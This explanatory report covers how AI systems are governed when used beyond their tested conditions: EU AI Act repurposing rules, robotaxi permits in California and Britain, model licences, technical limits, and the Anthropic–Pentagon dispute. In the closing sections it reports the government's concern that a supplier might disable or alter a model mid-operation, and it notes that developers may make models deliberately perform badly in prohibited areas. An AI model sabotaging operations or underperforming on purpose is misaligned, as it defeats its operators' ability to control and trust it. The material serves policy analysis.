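It is also unclear what happens if a deployer uses an unaltered high-risk system for a new purpose, because the definition requires "a change to an AI system". The deployer would at least be ignoring the instructions. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

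When the provider changes, the original supplier must give the new provider technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing. The Omnibus spells out these duties but keeps an exception for suppliers who have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a supplier who never wanted the new use, but it could leave a deployer legally responsible for assessing software whose documentation it cannot get. Suppliers also have a strong incentive to include such a prohibition in their standard terms.

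### A crowd counter from festival to station

Suppose a town hires software that estimates crowd density in front of a festival stage, and the supplier has tested it on footage of outdoor concerts. A rail company then uses it every day in a station, and a year later starts using it to flag individuals' behaviour.

At the festival, the software counts people without identifying them or inferring anything about them. That purpose is not listed in Annex III, so the software is not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment.

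The move to the station probably does not change this. Annex III covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in railways. Separate product laws cover rail equipment, and a crowd counter connected to ordinary cameras is unlikely to be a safety component under them. The station has pillars, low ceilings, artificial light and commuters walking in opposite directions, so the old test results may not show how well the software counts people there. But the AI Act does not require anyone to test the software again. It also does not require the rail company to follow the instructions, because Article 26 covers only high-risk systems.

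Flagging individuals can change the classification, depending on what the software looks for:

| What the software flags | Status under the Act | Who must assess it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has fallen or entered a closed area | Probably not high-risk | Nobody |
| Aggression or bad intentions, inferred from posture or movement | High-risk, as emotion recognition | The provider, with an outside assessor unless it follows official standards |
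| A face or gait that matches a watchlist | High-risk, but live use for policing in public places is prohibited with narrow exceptions | As above, where use is allowed |
| The risk that someone will commit a crime, judged solely from a profile or personality traits | Prohibited | No assessment can make it lawful |

If the rail company repurposes the crowd counter on its own initiative, it becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment. If the supplier sells behaviour detection as a new function, the supplier is responsible. Having a guard check every alert does not affect whether the purpose is in Annex III, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

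The boundary between the first two rows is easy to exploit. The European Commission considers that software uses biometric data when it infers emotions from posture, but not when it follows a red scarf or spots a suspicious object in a station. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) also excludes merely detecting obvious gestures, unless the software uses them to infer emotions. A supplier could therefore advertise an alert for "raised arms" instead of "aggression", even if guards respond to both in the same way.

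The station is also a workplace, and the cameras film ticket inspectors as well as passengers. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits inferring workers' emotions there except for medical or safety reasons, so the company would have to exclude its staff or show that the safety exception applies.

The exceptions allow police to use live face recognition to look for victims of certain crimes or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority normally has to authorise it beforehand, with limits on time, place and the people sought.

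Detecting most of the events in the French Olympic trial, such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, resembles the uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. So the Act would probably not have required a new conformity assessment when Parliament extended the trial to more places and to 2030, even if the postponed rules had applied.

### Testing in real conditions

The Act has its own form of temporary deployment. Article 60 lets a provider try out a high-risk system in real conditions before releasing it. The provider first writes a plan that sets out the test's methods and its "geographical, population and temporal scope", which amounts to recording much of the evaluated scope in advance. The main conditions are:

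- *Approval.* A national regulator must approve the plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, that counts as approval unless national law rules this out.
- *Time.* A test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the regulator beforehand and explains why.
- *Registration.* The provider registers the test in an EU database, where police tests go into a section closed to the public.
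- *Consent.* Participants must give informed consent, and can leave at any time and have their data deleted.
- *Reversal.* People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- *Ending.* The provider reports the end of the test and its final results to the regulator.

The time limit can affect the design of a test. At one fire per site each month, a 12-month test would need at least six sites to record the 62 fires in the earlier example.

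Consent is a larger obstacle for cameras because a rail company can't ask every passenger in a busy station. Article 60 therefore suits trials of hiring or teaching software much better. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people in it, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Officers could hardly stop people on the basis of the alerts, so the test could measure how often the software is right but not how officers behave when it is wrong.

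CERRE notes that systems outside the high-risk category do not seem to have an equivalent testing route. The crowd counter can go straight into daily use, so its supplier does not need one.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The period depends on the project's size and complexity, and the authorities can extend it or stop the testing. A provider who follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage.

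Sandbox results can support later approval. At the end, the authority writes an exit report and, if the provider asks, confirms what the provider did successfully in the sandbox. The provider may use both documents in its conformity assessment, and regulators and outside assessors must take them "positively into account" to speed up the process (Article 57(7)). The documents do not replace the assessment, and an assessor should also check that the sandbox resembled the intended setting.

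The European Union gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than first planned. It also extended Article 60, which covers real-world testing, to high-risk AI in more regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing rules.

Article 46 lets a regulator permit emergency use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using the system first and ask for authorisation during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, the services must stop using the system at once and discard all its results. The permission is temporary and the assessment must be completed "without undue delay", but the Act sets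 no maximum number of days.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most prohibitions in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Testing in real conditions under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that emotion recognition is in use, with an exception for lawful crime detection (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
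| High-risk rules for Annex III uses (Articles 6 to 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus postponed both the duty to follow instructions and the rule that turns a deployer into a provider. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and on monitoring by providers, but these have little effect until the high-risk classification applies. A rail company that switched on aggression detection today would have to respect the prohibitions and would normally have to tell passengers about it, but the Act would not yet require an assessment. Data protection law applies regardless of the postponement.

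The European Union says the delay was needed because technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time, and companies would have faced much higher costs without them. This is reasonable because providers cannot easily follow an unfinished standard. The delay also gives providers more time to put systems on the market under the old rules.

### Systems already in service

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one aggression detector in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without an assessment once the rules apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the Act sets no such deadline for systems intended for private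 buyers.

A rail company that repurposed its crowd counter in November 2027 would therefore probably avoid the assessment it would need if it waited until January 2028. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to leave a system's design unchanged, even though the people and places around it keep changing.

A new purpose might end the exemption even if the system's design stays the same. Article 111 mentions only changes in design, but a recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, and a change of purpose can count as one. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, operators of older systems can argue that only a design change ends the exemption.

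### Broad purposes, self-assessment and security exemptions

A provider can avoid later reassessments by defining the intended purpose broadly at the start. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because it determines who has to do the next assessment. If the hiring software's documents had covered all jobs and promotions, the retailer could have used it for both without becoming a provider.

A broader purpose formally requires more testing, because the provider must test the system for everything it claims. But most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and a provider might test a system thoroughly on shop workers and hardly at all on managers. A regulator with enough staff and a reason to look can check the documents later.

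If a provider markets a general-purpose AI system for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in one sentence of the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them.

Providers can also exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if they decide it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. They cannot exempt a system that profiles people. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The provider must still register the system and document its reasoning, but the Omnibus removed the short summary of reasons from the registration form, so outsiders will find it harder to notice a weak argument.

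The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. According to a recital, such a system comes under the Act if it is used for policing or civilian purposes, even temporarily. The Act would therefore apply to a counter-terrorism tool that police later use against shoplifters, but it could be enforced only if someone outside the security service knew about the new use.

Using a system for longer than planned is not in itself a substantial modification, so a six-week pilot can become a ten-year installation without a new conformity assessment. Two rules on high-risk systems partly address this. Certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for Annex III systems, and renewal requires a reassessment, but few systems other than biometric ones need such a certificate. Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess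 how most Annex III systems affect people's rights, and to state how long and how often they plan to use them. They must update the assessment if the period changes, but they don't have to retest the system.

### The case for a high threshold

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. CERRE worries that the threshold for a new purpose could be set too low. In its example, university teachers use a chatbot to draft exam exercises and sample answers, then grade the students themselves. If that made the university the provider of a high-risk system, it would have to assess software it did not build and can't inspect. The example is realistic, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes its paper, and all three would benefit from a high threshold.

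Tight rules could also discourage adaptations that make a system safer. In the Swiss breast-screening study, a separate cut-off for one make of machine helped the program catch more cancers. If such an adjustment required a new conformity assessment, a hospital might keep the worse setting.

Under the Act, a change that the provider foresaw and assessed is not a substantial modification. A supplier with 200 hospital customers could therefore test a range of cut-offs once and let each hospital choose within it. When a new assessment is necessary, the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, does not require repeating tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

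These arguments are strongest for adjustments that keep the same purpose. They are much weaker for the rail company's last step, where people who had only been counted could be approached by a guard because of how they move.

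## Permits limited to tested conditions: automated vehicles

Under the EU AI Act, a rail company could take over a festival's crowd counter without testing it again, but in California a company cannot send its robotaxis (self-driving taxis) into a new city until the state approves. The company's permit covers an *operating domain*, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours that the company designed the vehicles for and in which the state lets them drive.

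### What the domain contains

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes its domain in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026):

| Condition | Waymo's domain in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that ride-hailing uses, including freeways, rural roads and car parks |
| Speeds | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road |
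| Hours | Day and night |
| Places | The area on an attached map |

Only the map and the snow rule exclude much. Waymo can also set tighter limits itself, for example at certain hours or around certain road features.

A vehicle can easily check some of these limits by comparing its continuously calculated position with the map and using a clock for the hours. Weather is harder because the software has to determine from sensor data whether snow has become widespread. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, which contains the state's deployment rules, requires the company to explain how the vehicle recognises such weather and to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain.

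A vehicle outside the domain must reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. If a test driver is on board, the driver can take over. Otherwise the vehicle may continue to a safer place, out of the traffic lanes if possible, and stop there, sometimes with help from remote staff. Stopping can also be dangerous. San Diego's transit agency worried that stranded Waymo vehicles could block its trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

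### Three permits and seven changes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised its automated vehicle rules in April 2026. A company goes through three stages. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 contains the testing rules. The mileages below are for ordinary cars.

| Permit | What the company needs first | What it must identify | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the domain | Each vehicle, its software version and the test drivers | Two years, renewable |
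| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver, throughout the domain | Each vehicle, its software version and the domain | Two years, renewable |
| Deployment | 50,000 more miles, without a driver if the service will have none | The domain, the vehicle models and any conditions the vehicles cannot handle | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

At each stage the company also submits a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. It needs another permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to charge passengers.

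Once a company has a deployment permit, it must submit a new application for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, the removal of a restricted condition, a new vehicle model, and different days or hours. CLEWICU's change plan instead lists the changes its maker may make without asking.

A company that wants to add freeways applies for a new road type and usually a higher speed. To drive in fog when its permit excludes it, the company applies to remove that condition. To expand to a new city, it applies for a new area. Serving an airport inside the mapped area may not require a change to the DMV permit, but the company still needs permission to pick up passengers there. Waymo got permission for San José's airport in September 2025, the first such permission in California, according to KTVU's *Waymo expands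 to Bay Area freeways, San Jose airport*.

A software update requires a new application only if it brings one of the seven listed changes. The company could therefore replace much of the driving software in the same cars on the same streets without applying again, even though the tests mainly evaluated the software.

Each application needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the requested domain. That distance is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a type of failure has not occurred in *n* miles, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. For 25,000 miles, that only rules out failures more frequent than one in about 8,300 miles. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles do no worse.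 Evidence about rarer failures therefore has to come from the safety case and simulations.

### Waymo's largest expansion in California

Waymo's permitted area has grown in steps. In 2023 the CPUC let Waymo carry paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It added parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that on 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, covering the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The DMV also approved a new vehicle, the Ojai.

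Waymo told the regulators that its technology transfers very well to new places, but that it validates performance in each one before removing the driver. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo filed a revised passenger safety plan in January 2026. The plan was supported by 29 organisations and individuals, but San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested. In May, staff asked for more information about children riding alone and passengers' safety during major disruptions such as power cuts. They approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

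The staff rejected both protests because they could decide only whether the passenger plan met the CPUC's requirements. The DMV is responsible for whether the vehicles drive safely. Its rules require companies to notify local authorities but do not give those authorities a veto. The transit agency had a reasonable question about its trolley tracks, but neither process required anyone to get the agency's agreement.

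### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the next day but did not mention the second movement, and the video they saw ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to show the whole video but had connection problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

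On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the driverless testing permit. The suspension had no end date, and police could impound any vehicle Cruise operated in violation of it. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

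The crash happened inside the permitted domain, on a city street at night, so limits on place and time could not have prevented it. Pulling out of traffic after a crash is normally sensible, but it was dangerous here because the software did not respond properly to a person under the car, a rare condition that 50,000 ordinary miles would probably not include.

The DMV's power to suspend worked, but the agency learned what it needed to know late and partly by luck. The 2026 rules require companies to explain in their safety cases how they investigate crashes and share information about them. The rules also require a recorder that saves sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The movement Cruise failed to disclose came after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum would not have captured it.

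### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, citing millions of freeway miles driven with employees and guests on board (Waymo, *Taking riders further safely with freeways*, 2025). Freeways had been in its approved domain since at least March 2025, so the decision to admit the public was apparently Waymo's own.

By June 2026, Waymo vehicles had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The company recalled almost its whole fleet because the vehicles could not reliably recognise work zones and closed ramps on freeways. A software recall usually means an update. Waymo also paused freeway trips in California, then later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered another closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press' *California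 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Around the same time, a Waymo vehicle appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

Six days after the Burlingame incident, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before officials could finish investigating. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The ban covers deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so Waymo can apparently still test there with a driver. The company also paused freeway trips in its other markets.

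Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later in November it issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals, each covering all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Total mileage is a poor guide to performance in such conditions. Suppose a vehicle meets a closed lane once every 1,000 freeway miles and mishandles one closure in 50. In 25,000 miles it would meet about 25 closures and have a 60% chance of mishandling none of them. In a million miles it would meet 1,000 closures and mishandle about 20. Waymo had driven far more than 25,000 miles on freeways, but judging how well its vehicles handled closures requires knowing how many they had met and how often a driver had stepped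 in.

If work zones were excluded from the domain, a vehicle could obey that limit only by recognising them, and its failure to do so was the original fault. A freeway ban works because the vehicle needs only its map to comply. The 2026 rules offer another solution for hazards that officials know about. Officials can send the company an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

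The freeway ban was also much narrower than the Cruise suspension. Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets, where these faults had not appeared in the same form. The DMV can now restrict a permit by area, road type, weather, hours or fleet size, or require a driver on board. A regulator may act sooner if it does not have to shut down a whole business.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives Britain a similar system. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only in specified locations and circumstances, where it must be able to drive safely and legally. The Act sets the general aim that such vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

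Passenger services can get a separate permit, which specifies the area, the vehicles and a period of up to five years. California's deployment permit, by contrast, has no expiry date. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, a power that San Diego wanted but did not have. The government planned to allow the first pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027. Waymo and the British company Wayve have announced plans for robotaxis in London. Waymo's driving record in the US is only partial evidence for London, because people drive on the left there.

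### What cameras and language models lack

Permits like these depend on several conditions that robotaxis meet unusually well:

| Condition | Robotaxis | Video analysis | General-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable boundaries | Mostly: place, road type and hours | Place and hours, but not crowding or the response to an alert | Few, because users describe tasks in words |
| One identifiable operator | Yes | Often a supplier, a camera owner and the police | The developer, plus many businesses and users |
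| Records of failures | Sensor logs, and crashes that people notice | Alerts, but seldom missed events | Conversations on the developer's servers, but often not the consequences |
| A regulator that can stop use quickly | Yes | Partly, if it knows about the use | Hardly, once people have downloaded the model |

Permits for video analysis could come fairly close to those for automated vehicles. A permit could name the cameras, the events to detect, the software version and the hours of use, and a software lock could enforce some of these limits. The French trial already limits purposes and places, but it doesn't require new test results for a new kind of place.

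Limiting permits to tested conditions is harder for language models. A company can keep a robotaxi within a city's boundary, but there is no similarly clear boundary between a general question about medicines and a patient's request for a dose. Permits would work better for a specific product, such as a hospital's tool for summarising records, where one organisation controls who uses it and for what task.

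### The cost of waiting

Critics of staged permits argue that delay leads to more deaths if the vehicles drive better than people. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California supported the 2026 expansion. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that introducing vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people and improving them in use would save many more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

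The harm from a delay depends on how much robotaxi driving it prevents. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 85% fewer. If the CPUC's six and a half months of review prevented a million robotaxi miles a month, the delay resulted in about one extra serious-injury crash. At ten million miles a month, it resulted in about 11. The number may be lower, because Waymo had announced no timetable for the new area when the DMV approved it and might not have had enough vehicles ready.

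The calculation also assumes that the safety record transfers to the new conditions. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covered surface streets, so it was good evidence for expanding to similar streets in Sacramento but much weaker evidence for expanding to freeways.

The objection is stronger for trucks. They advanced in Texas while California effectively barred them, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. California now accepts applications but requires 500,000 test miles at each stage. Up to 400,000 of those miles can be driven elsewhere if the company supplies the same reports.

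The testing requirements are also poorly matched to the changes they cover. The legal blog Inside Global Tech warns that every listed change brings new mileage, paperwork and waiting time. A company that wants to run an hour later in the evening faces the same 25,000-mile minimum as one adding freeways. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that in two and a half days, so the minimum burdens Waymo much less than a start-up with five cars. Requiring a set number of encounters with the new condition, such as closed lanes or dense fog, would make small changes less burdensome and test large ones better.

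## Contract terms and technical limits on use

California can order Waymo off its freeways, but most AI software needs no permit that a regulator could restrict. Its supplier or buyer can still limit its use, either in writing or in the software itself. Four written tools are common:

| Tool | Who sets the limit | How anyone notices a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope statement in a model's documentation | The developer | Mostly by chance | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the statement |
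| Behavioural-use licence for a downloadable model | The developer | Complaints, journalists or researchers | The developer can object or sue, if it can find the user |
| Usage policy for a model on the provider's servers | The provider | The provider's own monitoring | A blocked request or a closed account |
| Procurement clause | The buyer, in negotiation with the supplier | Inspections and logs that the contract requires | Withheld payment, damages or termination |

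### Model cards and licences

A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it. *Out-of-scope uses* are those the developer did not design the model for. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) recommends that model cards list these uses, situations where people might misapply the model, and better alternatives for those situations.

Many model cards do not list out-of-scope uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Automated checks would find even less. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked at machine-readable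 lists of components for about 98,000 models and found the field for intended use empty in every one, probably because the software that produces these lists does not fill it in, even when the card has the information.

A warning in a model card has little legal force by itself, so some developers put restrictions in the licence. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let people download and adapt a model but prohibit certain uses, such as spreading disinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) reports that 12.1% of the almost 650,000 Hugging Face models with any licence had one of this kind, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence, which does not restrict what the model is used for.

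Contract clauses that limit use mostly prohibit particular purposes. A developer can use them to ban surveillance, but a hospital usually wouldn't breach them by using a permitted medical model on patients unlike those it was tested on.

The restrictions also tend to disappear when programmers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 4.2% of the steps from a model with an AI-specific licence to an application kept that type of licence. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit with a different sample, found that 0.4% of such steps kept an AI-specific licence.

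Both studies track labels, so they do not show that anyone used a model for a prohibited purpose. An application's label may also describe only the programmer's own code. Even so, someone who installs the application may never learn about the restrictions.

Enforcement of usage terms is weak for legal and practical reasons. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to a usage policy. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without clear notice. It is also doubtful whether copyright, the basis of most open licences, protects a model's numerical parameters. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but releases most of them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad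 rights for any purpose. Neither the licence nor the model cards mention the policy.

Once someone downloads a model, its developer usually cannot see what happens to it. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and suggest public complaint systems and ways to trace a model's output. Supporters of open source think use restrictions would be wrong even if developers could enforce them, because anyone should be free to run software for any purpose.

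Licences may still influence companies whose lawyers check them, but they are much less likely to stop a small developer who has never read one or anyone who intends to misuse the model.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its terms more easily because it can monitor requests and close accounts. Outsiders need to know how often it does so, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks companies to disclose their enforcement methods and statistics. Monitoring works best for requests that are clearly forbidden. A provider may see a hospital request a summary of a patient's record without knowing whether the hospital has tested the model for that task.

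### Technical limits and how they fail

Software can enforce some limits without waiting for anyone to notice a breach:

| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Location lock | The software accepts video only from listed cameras | Someone moves a listed camera, or sends other video under its name |
| Expiring key | The software stops on the end date in a signed licence file | An operator sets the clock back, or the supplier issues a new key |
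| Disabled function | A setting blocks the function | An administrator changes the setting |
| Fixed threshold | Operators cannot change the score that triggers an alert | Conditions change, or an update alters what the scores mean |
| Separated data | Names and images are on different systems with different access rights | People with access to both combine them |
| Deletion schedule | The system erases records after a set time | Copies survive in backups or exported files |
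| Tamper-evident log | Later changes to the record become visible | The system never recorded the event, or its operator rebuilds the whole log |

Most of these failures happen without hacking. In Mainz, for example, the Luca app's encryption worked, but people who legitimately held the keys used them for a police inquiry. An expiring key has a similar weakness, because the supplier who can renew it usually profits from doing so. Requiring a second signature from an independent body would help.

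A fixed threshold can also be the wrong choice, because a crowd that is normal at a concert would be alarming on a staircase. In the French Olympic trial, staff could set thresholds by hand for each event and location, according to Reuters' *How France plans to use AI to keep Paris 2024 safe* (2024). The supplier could let staff adjust the threshold, but only within the range it has tested.

Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry *n* also depends on the one before it:

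h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

If an operator secretly changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the fingerprints of entry 40 and the 960 entries after it no longer match. The operator could recalculate them all, so the system should send its latest fingerprint to an outside body every night. The operator could then rewrite only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent without being caught. Such a log would show when someone had lowered a threshold, provided that the designers had set it to record threshold changes.

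### Functions that are switched off and functions that are absent

Before the Paris Games, Katia Roux of Amnesty International France told Reuters that video-analysis software could easily be used for facial recognition, calling it "simply a configuration choice". Matthias Houllier, a co-founder of the supplier Wintics, replied that his company's algorithms contained no method of identifying people, so facial recognition was "technically excluded".

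Both could be right, because Roux was describing this kind of software in general and Houllier was describing his own product. If a camera system comes with facial recognition switched off, as in Dallas, an administrator may be able to turn it on in minutes. If the function is absent, someone has to supply a watchlist and install a program that turns faces into templates.

A supplier can use a remote update to add a function that the system lacked when it was installed, and the existing cameras may already produce good enough pictures for it. A buyer who wants to keep a function out should therefore ask for a list of all installed models and control which updates the system accepts.

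The distinction is less clear for a general-purpose language model, which has no separate component for each task. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, but the underlying ability may remain. McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers who cannot enforce their licences may deliberately make their models perform badly in prohibited areas.

### A contract for a 60-day pilot

A public buyer can combine written and technical limits. Suppose a city wants software that warns of overcrowding at its main station during a 60-day trade fair. Its contract might include these terms:

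| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Named use | The software alerts staff when a platform holds more than three people per square metre. The supplier installs nothing that identifies people or judges their behaviour. |
| Places and hours | Twelve listed cameras, from 6 a.m. to midnight |
| Settings | One software version and one alert threshold. Any change needs the city's written approval and a repeat of the acceptance test. |
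| Evaluation | Reviewers whom the supplier does not pay check 200 random one-minute clips, including clips without alerts, and 100 more from the busiest hours. |
| Expiry | The key stops working after day 60. Issuing another requires signatures from the supplier and the city's auditor. |
| Deletion | The supplier deletes video after 72 hours and the evaluation clips by day 120. It may not train models on either. |
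| Removal | On day 1 the city pays €30,000 into an account that it can use only for removal. |
| Extension | The contract has no renewal option. Further use requires a new tender and a test at the proposed sites. |
| Breach | The city may inspect without notice, and withholds 20% of the fee until an inspector confirms removal and deletion. |

The extra clips matter because dangerous crowding is rare. If it occurs in 1% of minutes, 200 random clips will contain only about two examples.

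Paying for removal in advance changes the decision on day 60. Suppose removal costs €30,000 and another year of the software costs €20,000. If the city has not yet paid for removal, continuing looks €10,000 cheaper this year than stopping, even if the software is useless. The city will have to pay for removal eventually, but perhaps under another mayor. If the city has already deposited the money, stopping costs nothing more and continuing costs €20,000. The city must not get the deposit back for extending the contract, because that would reward it for keeping the system.

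Leaving out the renewal option is also deliberate. European Union procurement rules generally require a new tender for a substantial change to a public contract, but not for options that the original contract clearly described. A generous renewal option could therefore turn a 60-day pilot into a long installation without a new tender.

These terms have drawbacks. A tender can take months, so passengers might lose useful software in the meantime. Suppliers may charge more if they cannot expect a renewal, and a small town may have to accept their standard terms. The city could shorten the gap by preparing the tender during the pilot, as long as it waits for the evaluation before choosing a supplier.

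### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contract terms can also widen permitted use. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to accept the term without two exceptions.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic wanted to keep these two limits in the dispute.

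Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This argument concerns what the company's training and testing of the model could support. Its case on surveillance rested partly on its view that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, a concern that would remain even if Claude passed every test. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

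The government held that the military, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Having to call is a serious problem for a commander, but it concerns how to grant exceptions more than whether to have limits. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

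Only the contract limited how the department used the models. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. This gives less reason to fear sabotage, but it also means the limits depended on the department's willingness to follow them.

Anthropic gave its final refusal on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from the department's sensitive systems. He used two laws, and the cases went to different courts.

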